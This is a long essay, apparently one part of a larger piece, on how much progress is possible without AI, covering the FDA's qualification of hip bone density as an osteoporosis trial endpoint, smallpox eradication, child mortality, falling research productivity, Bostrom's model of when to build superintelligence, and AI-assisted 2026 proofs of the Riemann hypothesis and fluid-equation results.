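In December 2025, the FDA agreed that companies could test osteoporosis drugs by measuring bone density instead of counting broken bones. A small group of academics had been working towards that decision since 2013. They needed only old data and the FDA's agreement, not new biology or new trials. Few people were following the issue, whereas the FDA had reviewed Covid vaccines quickly under close public attention.

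Osteoporosis weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. More than 10 million Americans have it, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. About a quarter of people who break a hip die within a year, and only about half of the survivors regain their earlier mobility. Good drugs already exist. But as UCSF's *Regulatory qualification for DXA bone mineral density as a surrogate endpoint* (2022) explains, fear of very rare side effects has halved their use since 2008, so patients need new drugs they will be willing to take.

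### Why the trials are so large

Even people with weak bones don't break them often. Suppose researchers give a new drug to 5,000 women and a placebo to another 5,000. If 2% of the placebo group break a hip during the trial, and the drug prevents 40% of such fractures, about 100 women on the placebo will break a hip, compared with about 60 on the drug. Chance rarely produces a gap that big. With only 500 women in each group, the numbers would be about ten and six, which could easily happen by chance, so the trial couldn't show whether the drug worked.

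Existing drugs make fracture trials harder to run. Giving a placebo to a woman at high risk is unethical when effective treatment is available, so companies have to recruit women at lower risk, who break even fewer bones. They could compare the new drug with an old one instead, but the difference between two good drugs is smaller than that between a good drug and a placebo. In Healio's *Endpoints beyond fracture promise to facilitate shorter trials, new osteoporosis research* (2021), Sundeep Khosla of the Mayo Clinic says proving such a difference with fractures is "virtually impossible".

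A Phase 3 trial therefore typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years or more, and costs at least $500 million. Merck enrolled more than 16,000 women to test the drug odanacatib. The drug prevented fractures but raised the risk of stroke, and Merck abandoned it after spending about $1.6 billion in today's money.

Bone density is much easier to measure. A low-dose X-ray scan, which doctors have used since 1987, gives a result for every woman in a trial, including the great majority who never break a bone. Researchers call a measurement a surrogate endpoint when it replaces the outcome patients care about. Regulators already accept blood pressure as a surrogate endpoint for heart drugs and a measure of blood sugar for diabetes drugs.

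The Institute for Progress estimates that a trial using bone density would need only 500 to 1,000 people and less than 18 months, and could cost under $100 million. The 18-month estimate may be a little optimistic, because the FDA (2025) accepted a measure based on the change in hip density after 24 months.

### From 2013 to 2025

The academics' project, led by Dennis Black, Mary Bouxsein and Richard Eastell, eventually took the name SABRE, short for Study to Advance BMD as a Regulatory Endpoint (BMD is bone mineral density). To get a surrogate endpoint "qualified", or accepted for general use, a team now has to send the FDA a letter of intent, then a plan, then a full package of evidence.

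| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The team started collecting data from old trials |
| April 2016 | It sent the FDA its first letter of intent |
| August 2018 | It had data on about 155,000 people from 55 trials |
| 2019 and 2020 | It published its main statistical results |
| By March 2021 | The FDA had approved the letter, and the team had submitted a first plan |
| By September 2022 | The FDA had approved the plan |
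| August 2023 | The team submitted the full package |
| March 2024 | The FDA promised a decision by January 2025 |
| 19 December 2025 | The FDA qualified hip density as a surrogate endpoint |

Accounts differ on the dates of the middle steps. The Institute for Progress dates the letter of intent to 2018, but FNIH's *Legacy Biomarker Qualification Project Status Update 1* (2016), from the foundation that supported the project, has a submission date of 26 April 2016 and refers to the FDA's reply to the original letter that year. The update also contains data from August 2018, so 2018 is probably the date of the update, not the letter. In the meantime, Congress had created the three-stage procedure in a 2016 law.

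The other conflict is about the final submission. The American Society for Bone and Mineral Research (ASBMR, 2023) announced in November 2023 that the team had submitted its "full qualification plan". A UCSF grant record, *Planning for biomarker qualification, implementation and dissemination for BMD* (2024), dates the full package to August. These are almost certainly the same submission, since the FDA had already approved the plan a year earlier.

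The FDA took 28 months to decide after receiving the full package. In March 2024 it said it would rule within ten months (ASBMR, 2024), but it missed that deadline by eleven months. The final database covered 52 randomised trials and 160,000 patients, with data from about 15 companies (ASBMR, *FDA Qualifies First Surrogate Endpoint for Use in Osteoporosis Clinical Trials*, 2025).

### What an R² above 0.65 means

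To test whether density could stand in for fractures, the SABRE team treated each trial as one point on a graph. A point is further to the right if density rose more on the drug than on the placebo, and lower down if the drug prevented more fractures. The team then fitted a straight line through the points, giving more weight to the more precise trials. R² measures how closely the points follow the line:

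R² = 1 − (variation around the line ÷ variation around the average)

R² would be 1 if every trial were exactly on the line, and close to 0 if density had nothing to do with fractures. An R² of 0.65 means differences in density account for about two-thirds of the variation between trials in how well the drugs prevented fractures.

This is a fact about trials. Kawaguchi (2026), in *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD*, stresses that a woman whose own density has risen can't use it to work out how likely she is to break a bone. That isn't a problem for approving drugs, because a regulator only needs to know whether the drug works on average.

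Researchers often treat 0.65 as the target for a good surrogate, though there is no official threshold. The Institute for Progress points out that diastolic blood pressure scores just 0.58, although researchers have long accepted it as a stand-in for stroke. Vilaca, Schini and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between treatment-related changes in total hip BMD*, give these figures for hip density, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

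| Type of fracture | R² after 12 months | R² after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Spine | 0.59 (0.19 to 0.75) | 0.73 (0.33 to 0.84) |
| Hip | 0.27 (0.00 to 0.54) | 0.41 (0.02 to 0.65) |
| All fractures | 0.44 (0.10 to 0.64) | 0.66 (0.25 to 0.80) |

So density meets the target for spinal fractures and for all fractures together, but not for hip fractures, which are the most dangerous. This may be partly because hip fractures are rare, so each trial gives only a rough estimate of how many the drug prevented. The resulting scatter lowers R² even if density is a good guide.

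The team also calculated how much density has to rise before a regulator can be confident that a drug works, meaning that even the pessimistic end of the prediction shows fewer fractures. After 24 months, density has to have risen by 1.43% more than on placebo for spinal fractures, and by 3.07% more for broken hips.

### The drug that made bones denser and weaker

The FDA had a good reason to be careful. In the 1980s many researchers already considered bone density a good surrogate. Then Lawrence Riggs and colleagues gave sodium fluoride or a placebo to 202 women with osteoporosis. Density in the lower spine rose by 35% in the fluoride group, but the two groups had similar numbers of new spinal fractures. Elsewhere in the body, the fluoride group had 72 fractures and the placebo group had 24.

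Cochrane's *Fluoride can increase bone mineral density at the lumbar spine* reviewed 11 trials and also found that fluoride raised spinal density, by about 16% after four years, without significantly reducing spinal fractures. The risk of non-spinal fractures rose by 85%. From the mid-1990s, companies had to run large fracture trials to get osteoporosis drugs approved.

SABRE's supporters reply that fluoride was exceptional. It enters the bone mineral and replaces part of its chemical structure, which makes the bone denser but more brittle. Almost all other osteoporosis drugs slow the cells that break bone down or stimulate the cells that build it. Companies now also have to show in animals that a drug that increases bone density also makes bone stronger. Khosla says fluoride would never reach a clinical trial today.

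That answer is convincing for fluoride, but less so for a future drug with unexpected effects. In Riggs's trial, fluoride also raised density by 12% in the hip, at the top of the thigh bone. SABRE's threshold is about 3%, so a similar drug could probably pass the new test, and its flaw would have to be found in the animal studies.

In 2018 the SABRE team had proposed that, as a safeguard, companies should also show a reduction in spinal fractures in people. Fluoride would have failed this test. In its decision, the FDA instead describes density as an alternative to fracture endpoints.

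*Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials* (Vilaca, Lui and colleagues, 2025) found that density predicted fractures about equally well when the analysis included drugs that work in different ways. But only two of the placebo-controlled trials with 24-month results tested a drug outside the main class, and none tested fluoride. Kawaguchi reasonably suggests that a drug with a new mechanism may need more evidence.

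Smaller trials also miss rare side effects. If a drug raised the proportion of women who have a stroke from 2% to 2.6%, a trial with 8,000 women in each group would have about 208 strokes on the drug and 160 on the placebo, enough to worry regulators. With 400 in each group, there would be about ten and eight, too small a difference to raise concern. Gayle Lester, who used to chair the project, suggests approving drugs on density and then following patients for years. Some patients might be harmed before anyone noticed, but if a fracture trial costs too much for anyone to run, patients never get the drug.

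### Good drugs, little investment

In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo uses osteoporosis to argue that better drug design won't produce many more treatments by itself. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had speculated that trials might take only a year once AI designed better drugs. Teslo replies that a trial's chance of success is separate from its speed.

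Osteoporosis is a good test because its drugs have a high chance of success. If researchers remove a rat's ovaries, it loses bone much as a woman does after menopause, and drugs that work in these rats usually work in people. About 84% of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58% for all diseases, yet only two drug candidates are in late-stage development.

As a rough calculation, if a Phase 3 trial costs $500 million and 84% of trials succeed, companies spend about $600 million on these trials for each drug that works. An AI that never chose a bad drug would reduce this to $500 million. If trials measured bone density instead of fractures and cost $100 million each, the figure would fall to about $120 million, even if the drugs were no better.

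Teslo also cites a 2015 study of cancer research. The FDA accepted short-term surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment. The study estimated that getting a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%. Blood cancers differ from solid tumours in other ways, so surrogates may not explain the whole gap in investment.

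Low use of existing drugs also discourages companies from working on osteoporosis. Fewer than 15% of patients who have broken a bone get any osteoporosis drug. Few patients took up romosozumab, the last new one the FDA approved, because of its price, its injections and a warning about heart risks. Cheaper trials would make it easier to develop a better drug, but they won't make doctors prescribe it.

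### What held SABRE up

Collecting the data took about five years. The trial results belonged to a dozen or more companies, and some had changed hands in mergers, so the team first had to find out who owned them. Most companies were willing to help, but each had its own legal requirements, and the files arrived in different formats. *Diabetes Mellitus and the Benefit of Antiresorptive Therapy on Fracture Risk*, which used the same database, mentions that some sponsors were "unable or unwilling" to provide data. Lester thought no other investigator could have won the companies' trust as Black did.

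The team was also short of money. SABRE had about $2 million for the twelve years, or 0.4% of the cost of one large fracture trial. At one point it accepted support from the National Dairy Council. The leaders did the work alongside their teaching and research, and Black said more data staff would have sped it up.

Funding was short because a qualified surrogate is a public good that any company can use. Academics had little reason to qualify one themselves, since they get more credit for discovering a new measure than for checking an old one.

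The third cause was the FDA. SABRE was the first team to qualify a surrogate endpoint under the new law, so some of the delay came from working out what evidence the FDA wanted. That doesn't fully explain why the final review took 28 months, when the FDA usually decides on a new drug about six months after the final submission.

### Better reasoning with the same incentives

If everyone had been perfectly rational, the project might have started much sooner. Two analyses of trials from before 2002 had already found that drugs which raised density more also prevented more fractures. But around that time, experts at a meeting organised by the National Institutes of Health and ASBMR decided that proof that a drug prevented fractures was still essential. The Institute for Progress thinks the fluoride story had made researchers too suspicious. In 1991, for example, some patients on another drug,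 etidronate, seemed to have more fractures in their third year. The increase was probably due to chance, but people took it as further evidence against relying on density.

A perfect reasoner would have become much more wary of drugs like fluoride after Riggs's trial, and only a little more wary of the rest. The work might then have started as much as ten years earlier, though somebody would still have had to want to do it.

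Once the project had started, better reasoning would have helped less, though some companies had a selfish reason to pay. Suppose an extra $2 million would have brought approval forward by two years, and a company had a 5% chance of starting a Phase 3 trial in that time. Using bone density as the measure would save it $400 million on the trial, so the earlier approval would be worth $20 million to it on average. It should pay the whole $2 million, even though its competitors would benefit for free.

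But much of the data belonged to companies that had already finished their trials. Eastell noted that these companies might think it unfair if later ones got an easier route. Cheaper trials would also bring them more competitors, so a purely selfish company might have helped less if it had thought harder about its interests.

Perfectly rational FDA reviewers might not have hurried either, because, as with the Covid vaccines, people would blame them for approving a bad surrogate measure, but hardly anyone would notice the drugs that companies never developed.

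### Different incentives, or AI for the paperwork

Changing the incentives would probably have saved the most time. Regulators could have required companies to deposit their trial data in a common format as a condition of approval. A government could also have given SABRE ten times its budget, which would have cost 4% as much as one fracture trial. If the FDA had decided within six months of receiving the full package, the project would have finished in early 2024, about 22 months sooner. Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* calls for predictable review times, enough resources and clearer accountability. With all of these changes, the project might have taken four or five years instead of twelve, though this is only a guess.

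AI could have done much of the clerical and statistical work, such as converting the files, checking them for errors, running the regressions and drafting the submissions. The team finished collecting data in 2018 but didn't publish its main analysis of individual patients until 2020, so AI might have saved a year or so there, and perhaps more during the exchanges with the FDA. It couldn't have given a company's permission to release the data, and getting that permission took up a large part of the first five years.

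SABRE succeeded without AI, and more staff could have done the work that AI would have done. But AI might make a project like this much easier to fund. If the work had cost $100,000 instead of $2 million, a single university could have funded it without waiting for companies to agree on who should pay.

AI may matter more for diseases that have no measure as good as bone density. Teslo thinks it could help find promising measures and determine whether they affect patients' health. The Institute for Progress expects that qualifying a new measure could take several decades under the current system, because researchers would first have to collect the data. AI could shorten the search, but researchers would still have to run trials to check that the measure predicts what happens to patients.

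Entera Bio, a small company developing a bone-building tablet, is among the first to benefit from SABRE. In July 2025, five months before the general decision, it announced that the FDA had agreed to a Phase 3 trial using hip density (Entera Bio, 2025). The company now plans to test the tablet in about 750 women and measure density after 12 months instead of 24, and says the FDA's feedback was positive (Entera Bio, 2026). Density after 12 months is a weaker guide to fractures than density after 24. The company expects results in the second half of 2028, fifteen years after SABRE began.

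## Smallpox eradication: a large improvement without AI

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century, and nobody has caught it outside a laboratory since 1977. People eradicated it without AI, so large improvements are possible without AI, though they may come much more slowly than with it.

### How the campaign worked

In 1796 Edward Jenner, an English country doctor, scratched material from a milkmaid's cowpox sore into an eight-year-old boy's arm. Cowpox is a mild relative of smallpox, and the boy stayed well when Jenner later exposed him to smallpox. Rich countries rid themselves of the disease over the next century and a half. In 1959 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Soviet proposal to eradicate it everywhere, but gave the programme very little money. By 1967, when WHO started an intensified programme, smallpox was still killing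 about two million people a year. The last person to catch it naturally was a hospital cook in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

The eradication campaign used simple tools. Liquid vaccine spoiled within days in tropical heat. In the early 1950s, Leslie Collier of the Lister Institute in London found a way to mass-produce freeze-dried vaccine that lasted for weeks without refrigeration. In the 1960s, Benjamin Rubin of the American company Wyeth made a forked needle that held a drop of vaccine between its prongs. It needed about a quarter as much vaccine as older methods, and a villager could learn to use it in minutes.

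The third improvement was a better choice of whom to vaccinate. Suppose each person with smallpox would infect five others if nobody were immune. Vaccinating 80% of people at random protects four of the five, so each case leads to one more and the outbreak stops growing but doesn't shrink. Late in 1966 William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, didn't have enough vaccine for that. He asked missionaries with radios to report cases, and his team vaccinated the people around each one. The outbreaks stopped, although fewer than half the people in the region had been vaccinated.

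This worked because smallpox is unusually easy to trace. People rarely pass it on before they have a visible rash, no animal carries it, and vaccination a few days after exposure usually still protects people. In India in the mid-1970s, more than 100,000 health workers went from house to house looking for cases.

The eradication programme took place during the Cold War. The Soviet Union donated about 1.4 billion doses of vaccine, and the United States provided money and staff, including the programme's director, D. A. Henderson.

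### Why it took so long

Even a completely selfish American government should have been willing to pay for the whole eradication programme, although eradication is a public good and each country might be expected to leave the cost to the others, like the fishing crews with their quota. The programme cost only about $300 million from 1967 onwards, of which the countries that still had smallpox paid about two-thirds. The United States alone was spending about $150 million a year on vaccination and other precautions against a disease it no longer had. If the American government valued money 5% less for each year of delay and expected no savings until 1980, paying for the whole programme would have been worthwhile with any chance of success above about 14%.

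The weak effort between 1959 and 1967 looks more like bad reasoning than bad incentives. In 1966 the intensified programme's budget passed by just two votes. The doubters had some evidence, since WHO's campaign to eradicate malaria was going badly, but smallpox was a much easier target than malaria, which mosquitoes carry. If the intensified programme had started in 1959 and gone equally well, it would have prevented about 16 million deaths. This estimate is probably somewhat too high, because the forked needle didn't exist yet.

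Poor organisation is harder to blame for the whole 163-year gap between the vaccine and the global programme. Thomas Jefferson wrote to Jenner in 1806 that future nations would know of smallpox only from history, but nobody could then have kept the vaccine fresh on a long journey through the tropics. By the 1920s the Dutch East Indies had a dried vaccine, and they seem to have eliminated smallpox in the late 1930s, though it returned after the war. Better organisation might therefore have brought the global campaign forward by about thirty years. For most of the century before that, the world also lacked a suitable vaccine, which is the sort of problem AI might have helped to solve sooner.

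### More than four million children a year

Applying existing knowledge everywhere could now save more than twice as many lives a year as smallpox took in 1967. According to WHO's *Child mortality (under 5 years)* (2026), 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, or 37.4 for every 1,000 births.

The EU's rate is about a tenth of that. FRED's *Infant Mortality Rate for the European Union* gives 3.2 deaths before the age of one per 1,000 births in 2023. Our World in Data's *The world is awful. The world is much better* (2018), in an updated version, gives 4.7 deaths per 1,000 before the age of fifteen, using figures for 2021. The EU's rate for children under five should be somewhere between the two. If every country had that rate, the number of deaths avoided each year would be between

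4.9 million × (1 − 4.7/37.4) ≈ 4.3 million

and

4.9 million × (1 − 3.2/37.4) ≈ 4.5 million.

That would save about as many lives every four or five years as Covid vaccines did in their first year. A world like the better parts of the EU would be hugely better for most families in Chad, although the LessWrong commenter, who expected a rational world to look like that, called it "not hugely better". Parrou and Kraus (2026) calculate in *Child mortality fell to a record low. Then progress stalled* that a boy born in Chad is 39 times as likely to die before his fifth birthday as a boy born in Norway.

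The main causes of these deaths are premature birth, complications during labour, pneumonia, diarrhoea and malaria. *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026), by UN IGME, the United Nations group that produces the estimates, concludes that the tools to prevent these deaths already exist. But some of the tools are much harder to supply than a forked needle. Almost half of the children who die are less than a month old, and saving them often takes a skilled midwife and a working hospital.

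War is part of the reason they go without. Children in fragile and conflict-affected countries die at nearly three times the rate of children elsewhere, according to WHO. If a quarter of the world's births happen in those countries, the death rate would be about 75 per 1,000 there and 25 elsewhere. Lowering the fragile countries' rate to 25 would then prevent about 1.6 million child deaths a year, a little over a third of the gap with the EU. Conflict is probably responsible for less than this, because these countries also tend to be poorer. Even 25 per 1,000 is around six times the EU's rate.

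Poverty and poor decisions account for the rest, and they are hard to separate. Income clearly doesn't explain all of it. In 2014 Nigerian children were about three times as likely as Bangladeshi children to die before the age of five, even though Nigeria had a higher income per person. Nigeria has more malaria and armed conflict, which explains some of the difference, but Bangladesh also made good choices. In the 1980s the charity BRAC sent workers to more than ten million homes to teach mothers to treat diarrhoea with water, salt and sugar.

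Although poverty limits what Niger can afford, the world as a whole could pay for much more. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Our World in Data recommends, has estimated that the best charities save a life for roughly $5,000. At that price, preventing 4.4 million deaths would cost $22 billion a year. The true cost would be much higher, since the best charities start with the lives that are cheapest to save. But even ten times as much, $220 billion a year, would be about a third of 1% of rich countries' combined income.

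Perfect rationality wouldn't make rich countries pay, though, because it wouldn't make anyone more generous. It would help parents, health ministries and donors get more from the money they already spend, and it might prevent some wars. A large part of the 4.4 million would probably remain unless people also cared more about strangers.

WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) reports that the decline in child deaths has slowed by more than 60% since 2015. The Gates Foundation's *Three takeaways from the 2025 Goalkeepers Report* (2025), which uses different estimates, projected that child deaths would rise in 2025 for the first time in a generation.

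### Are ideas running out?

Once every country has caught up with the EU, further progress depends on new discoveries, and these seem to be getting more expensive. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat economic growth as the product of two things:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

American growth has been fairly steady since the 1930s, while the number of researchers has multiplied, so research productivity must have fallen. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates that it halves about every 13 years and finds similar declines in particular fields. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

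Falling research productivity limits how much rationality could improve science. Suppose perfect reasoning doubled research productivity because scientists stopped running useless studies and defending failed theories. If productivity then kept halving every 13 years, the gain would be gone after 13 years. Adding researchers would also offset the decline only for a time. By UNESCO's count, the EU has about three times as many researchers per person as the world average. If the whole world matched the EU, the extra researchers would offset about 20 years of decline.

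However, the decline is partly a result of Bloom and colleagues measuring progress as percentage growth. If researchers add two years to life expectancy every decade, the percentage gain shrinks each time, but the two years are worth just as much to the people who live them. Science could therefore keep improving people's lives at a steady pace while its productivity, by this measure, kept falling.

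The supply of researchers may also shrink. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then decline. The economist Charles Jones has shown that in standard models of growth, a shrinking population can eventually bring progress almost to a halt. Suppose the number of inventors falls by 1% a year and each remains as productive as today. Measured in years of work by today's inventors, everything they will ever produce is

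1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100

All of the future would then contain only a century's worth of invention at the present rate.

AI researchers wouldn't depend on birth rates, so this is a good long-run argument for AI. It isn't very urgent, since the peak is more than fifty years away and most people who could become good scientists never get the chance. Preventing child deaths and improving schools would give some of them that chance.

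### Max H's list

In 2023 Max H, a LessWrong user, listed developments that could make the world much better without human-level AI. The list included technologies such as cheap solar and nuclear power, genetic engineering, treatments for ageing, and cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later). It also included reforms such as a tax on land, fewer occupational licences, and new cities with their own rules. Max H also imagined companies getting a drug approved by convincing a prediction market that it was safe and effective, with insurers covering the risk.

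Max H admitted that much of this was speculative and agreed that a good future would eventually need advanced AI, but argued that people have more time than they think.

Many of the commenters disagreed. One said that anti-ageing enthusiasts were improving measurements in their own blood and wouldn't know for decades whether they would live longer. SABRE had to solve the same problem for bone density, but the wait for anti-ageing results is much longer. Another expected the next sixty years to resemble the last sixty, but with older people and more regulations.

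They also argued about climate change. One person said a functional civilisation could have solved much of it already, because nuclear power has worked for decades. Another replied that energy accounts for only about three-quarters of emissions, and that developing countries may not want to pay more for clean power. Both objections are right, but solving three-quarters of the problem would still be a large improvement, if people could act together in time, which Hassabis doubts.

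The objections are much stronger against the technologies than against the reforms. A land tax or a better approval process requires no discovery, so falling research productivity doesn't affect it. Such reforms lack political support, which better reasoning by voters might provide. But if treating ageing takes several generations of trial and error, everyone now alive will die before the work is finished, and one commenter concluded that banning advanced AI would mean choosing death.

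### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has since turned this argument into a mathematical model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, mostly from ageing and disease. Giving every country the EU's child mortality rate would prevent only about 7% of all deaths.

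Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence cured ageing, everyone might have a healthy 20-year-old's risk of dying, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that superintelligence kills everyone. Launching it immediately, rather than never, then increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 97%.

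The result depends heavily on curing ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

People could also wait while researchers made the AI safer. The table shows the wait that maximises life expectancy in Bostrom's basic model.

| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years |
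| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

In the middle row, safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Under the model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. At that point, another year of research would raise the chance of success by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so waiting would reduce survival by about the same amount.

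Bostrom chooses to count only the interests of people who are alive now, although his earlier work argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made human extinction less likely. If future generations count, extinction is far worse than the deaths of the people who die in it, and the risks treated as acceptable in the model are far too high. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, but he suggests moving quickly towards the ability to build such AI and then perhaps pausing briefly before using it widely.

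The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds this reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom considers people's well-being but mostly ignores their preferences. Many people want humanity to continue after they die, and few would accept even a 1% risk of extinction in return for a chance to live to 1,000. Häggström also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a condition Bostrom doesn't mention.

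Consent matters even if Bostrom's numbers are right. A surgeon who is sure that an operation would help still needs the patient's consent. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point when Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong. Bostrom replied that one can work out the trade-offs without deciding who should make the choice.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out as a result. Bostrom answered that he wasn't claiming it is correct to consider only existing people. He thought that view deserved some weight alongside others, and noted that governments already spend far more on present citizens than on future ones.

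Adding up years of life can also make an outcome count as an improvement when hardly anyone would call it one. Bostrom notes that the risk in the model could stand for the share of people who die, rather than the chance that everyone does. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and gave the remaining 3% 1,400 years each would then count as an improvement in the model, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42.

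Bostrom concedes that the case for hurrying would be much weaker if people could live longer without superintelligence. If we became confident that ordinary medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than 10 years would now.

In the basic model, if treatments immediately cut death rates to a tenth of their present level and safety research still removed a tenth of the risk each year, it would be best to wait until the risk was below 2%, instead of 19%. If the risk started at 20%, the best wait would grow from eight months to about 24 years. Bostrom finds a smaller effect in a more detailed model, where people value the distant future less and most of the safety gains come soon after the AI exists.

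Cryonics could also weaken the case for hurrying to build superintelligence. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that Bostrom's calculation applies equally to freezing people. Even a 3% chance of waking up to another 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, and cryonics puts nobody else at risk. Bostrom agreed that progress on cryonics or ageing would be a good reason to wait longer for superintelligence. But he said that very few people have signed up for cronics and that research on ageing has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

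## AI in mathematics and the limits on faster research

How much AI can speed up research depends partly on how much of the work is thinking. Researchers testing a treatment for ageing have to wait for people to age, but mathematicians need little except time to think. AI should therefore help most in mathematics, and in 2026 it helped prove results that people had failed to prove for generations.

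### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis concerns prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which have no divisors except themselves and one (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

There are 25 primes up to 100, and they get rarer as numbers get larger. A formula estimates how many there are up to any number. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which encodes the primes, and proposed that all its zeros lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), this hypothesis gives the best possible limit on the estimate's error. For example, the formula predicts about 37.6 billion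 primes up to a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the actual number must be within about 1.1 million of that. Computers have already counted that far, and the error is only about 38,000. The claimed proof would guarantee a limit on the error even for numbers far too large for any computer to check.

Alpöge worked with Claude on the proof for months. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes him guiding the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

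The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and there is no paper to read. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that, according to Alpöge, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading 250,000 pages at 20 pages a day would take 34 years.

Checking it took one day. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had recently listed four things that can go wrong with a proof in Lean, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains how volunteers ruled out each of them:

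| What could go wrong | How they checked |
|---|---|
| The formal statement doesn't mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis | The statement was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had vetted it |
| The code doesn't run | Dozens of people ran it and got the same result |
| The code proves some other theorem | Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement and found that they matched |
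| A bug in Lean lets a false proof through | Several other checkers, in different programming languages, also accepted the proof |

Two of those checkers have themselves been formally proven unable to accept a false proof, assuming the usual foundations of mathematics are sound. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which sells Claude, but none of these checks depends on trusting him or the company.

On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. It was meant to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a broader version that Alpöge's code also covers. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after Vakil posted it, he reported that several people using AI models had found problems in it.

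Nobody knows how long people would have taken to prove the Riemann hypothesis without AI. They proved Fermat's Last Theorem without it, but that took more than 350 years. People could probably have proved the Riemann hypothesis eventually too, but AI may have saved decades or centuries.

### Fluids whose speed becomes infinite

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the speed somewhere in a smooth flow could grow without limit in a finite time. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster made heavy use of AI to prove that it can, even if no outside force acts on the fluid. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction.

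*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) outlines the method for Navier–Stokes. A computer builds an approximate flow that keeps repeating its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, and the proof then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, ranks the three results by how well people understand them. All three proofs have Lean versions. People can read the Euler proof, the Navier–Stokes proof is readable in principle but still needs a proper write-up, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis exists only in Lean.

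Readers can't assume that a Lean proof checks the written proof that comes with it. OpenAI announced its own AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September. In October, according to Torres, the researchers Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the accompanying Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. The theorem can still be true, since Lean checked a proof of it.

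These results won't directly change much outside mathematics. In a post on 3 September, before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that engineers and weather forecasters already simulate fluids well and know the limits of their methods. Solving the Navier–Stokes problem would interest them intellectually but wouldn't transform their work. Mathematicians valued the problem mostly for the methods they expected to invent while solving it.

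### The medallists' objection

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, often called the Nobel Prize of mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems but said that AI companies were harming mathematics by using such problems as a benchmark. In their view, solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

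In the past, the solution to a famous problem almost always contained new ideas. Other mathematicians spent years discussing and simplifying them until students could learn them from a textbook, and some eventually became tools that everyone uses. The medallists argue that this process could break down if AI produces true statements faster than people can absorb them. They also complained that companies rush to announce results without a careful write-up or proper credit to earlier work.

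Tao had described how this might happen with Navier–Stokes. AI tools had been on course to help solve the problem and prepare for further progress. He now feared a mostly AI-generated solution that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances".

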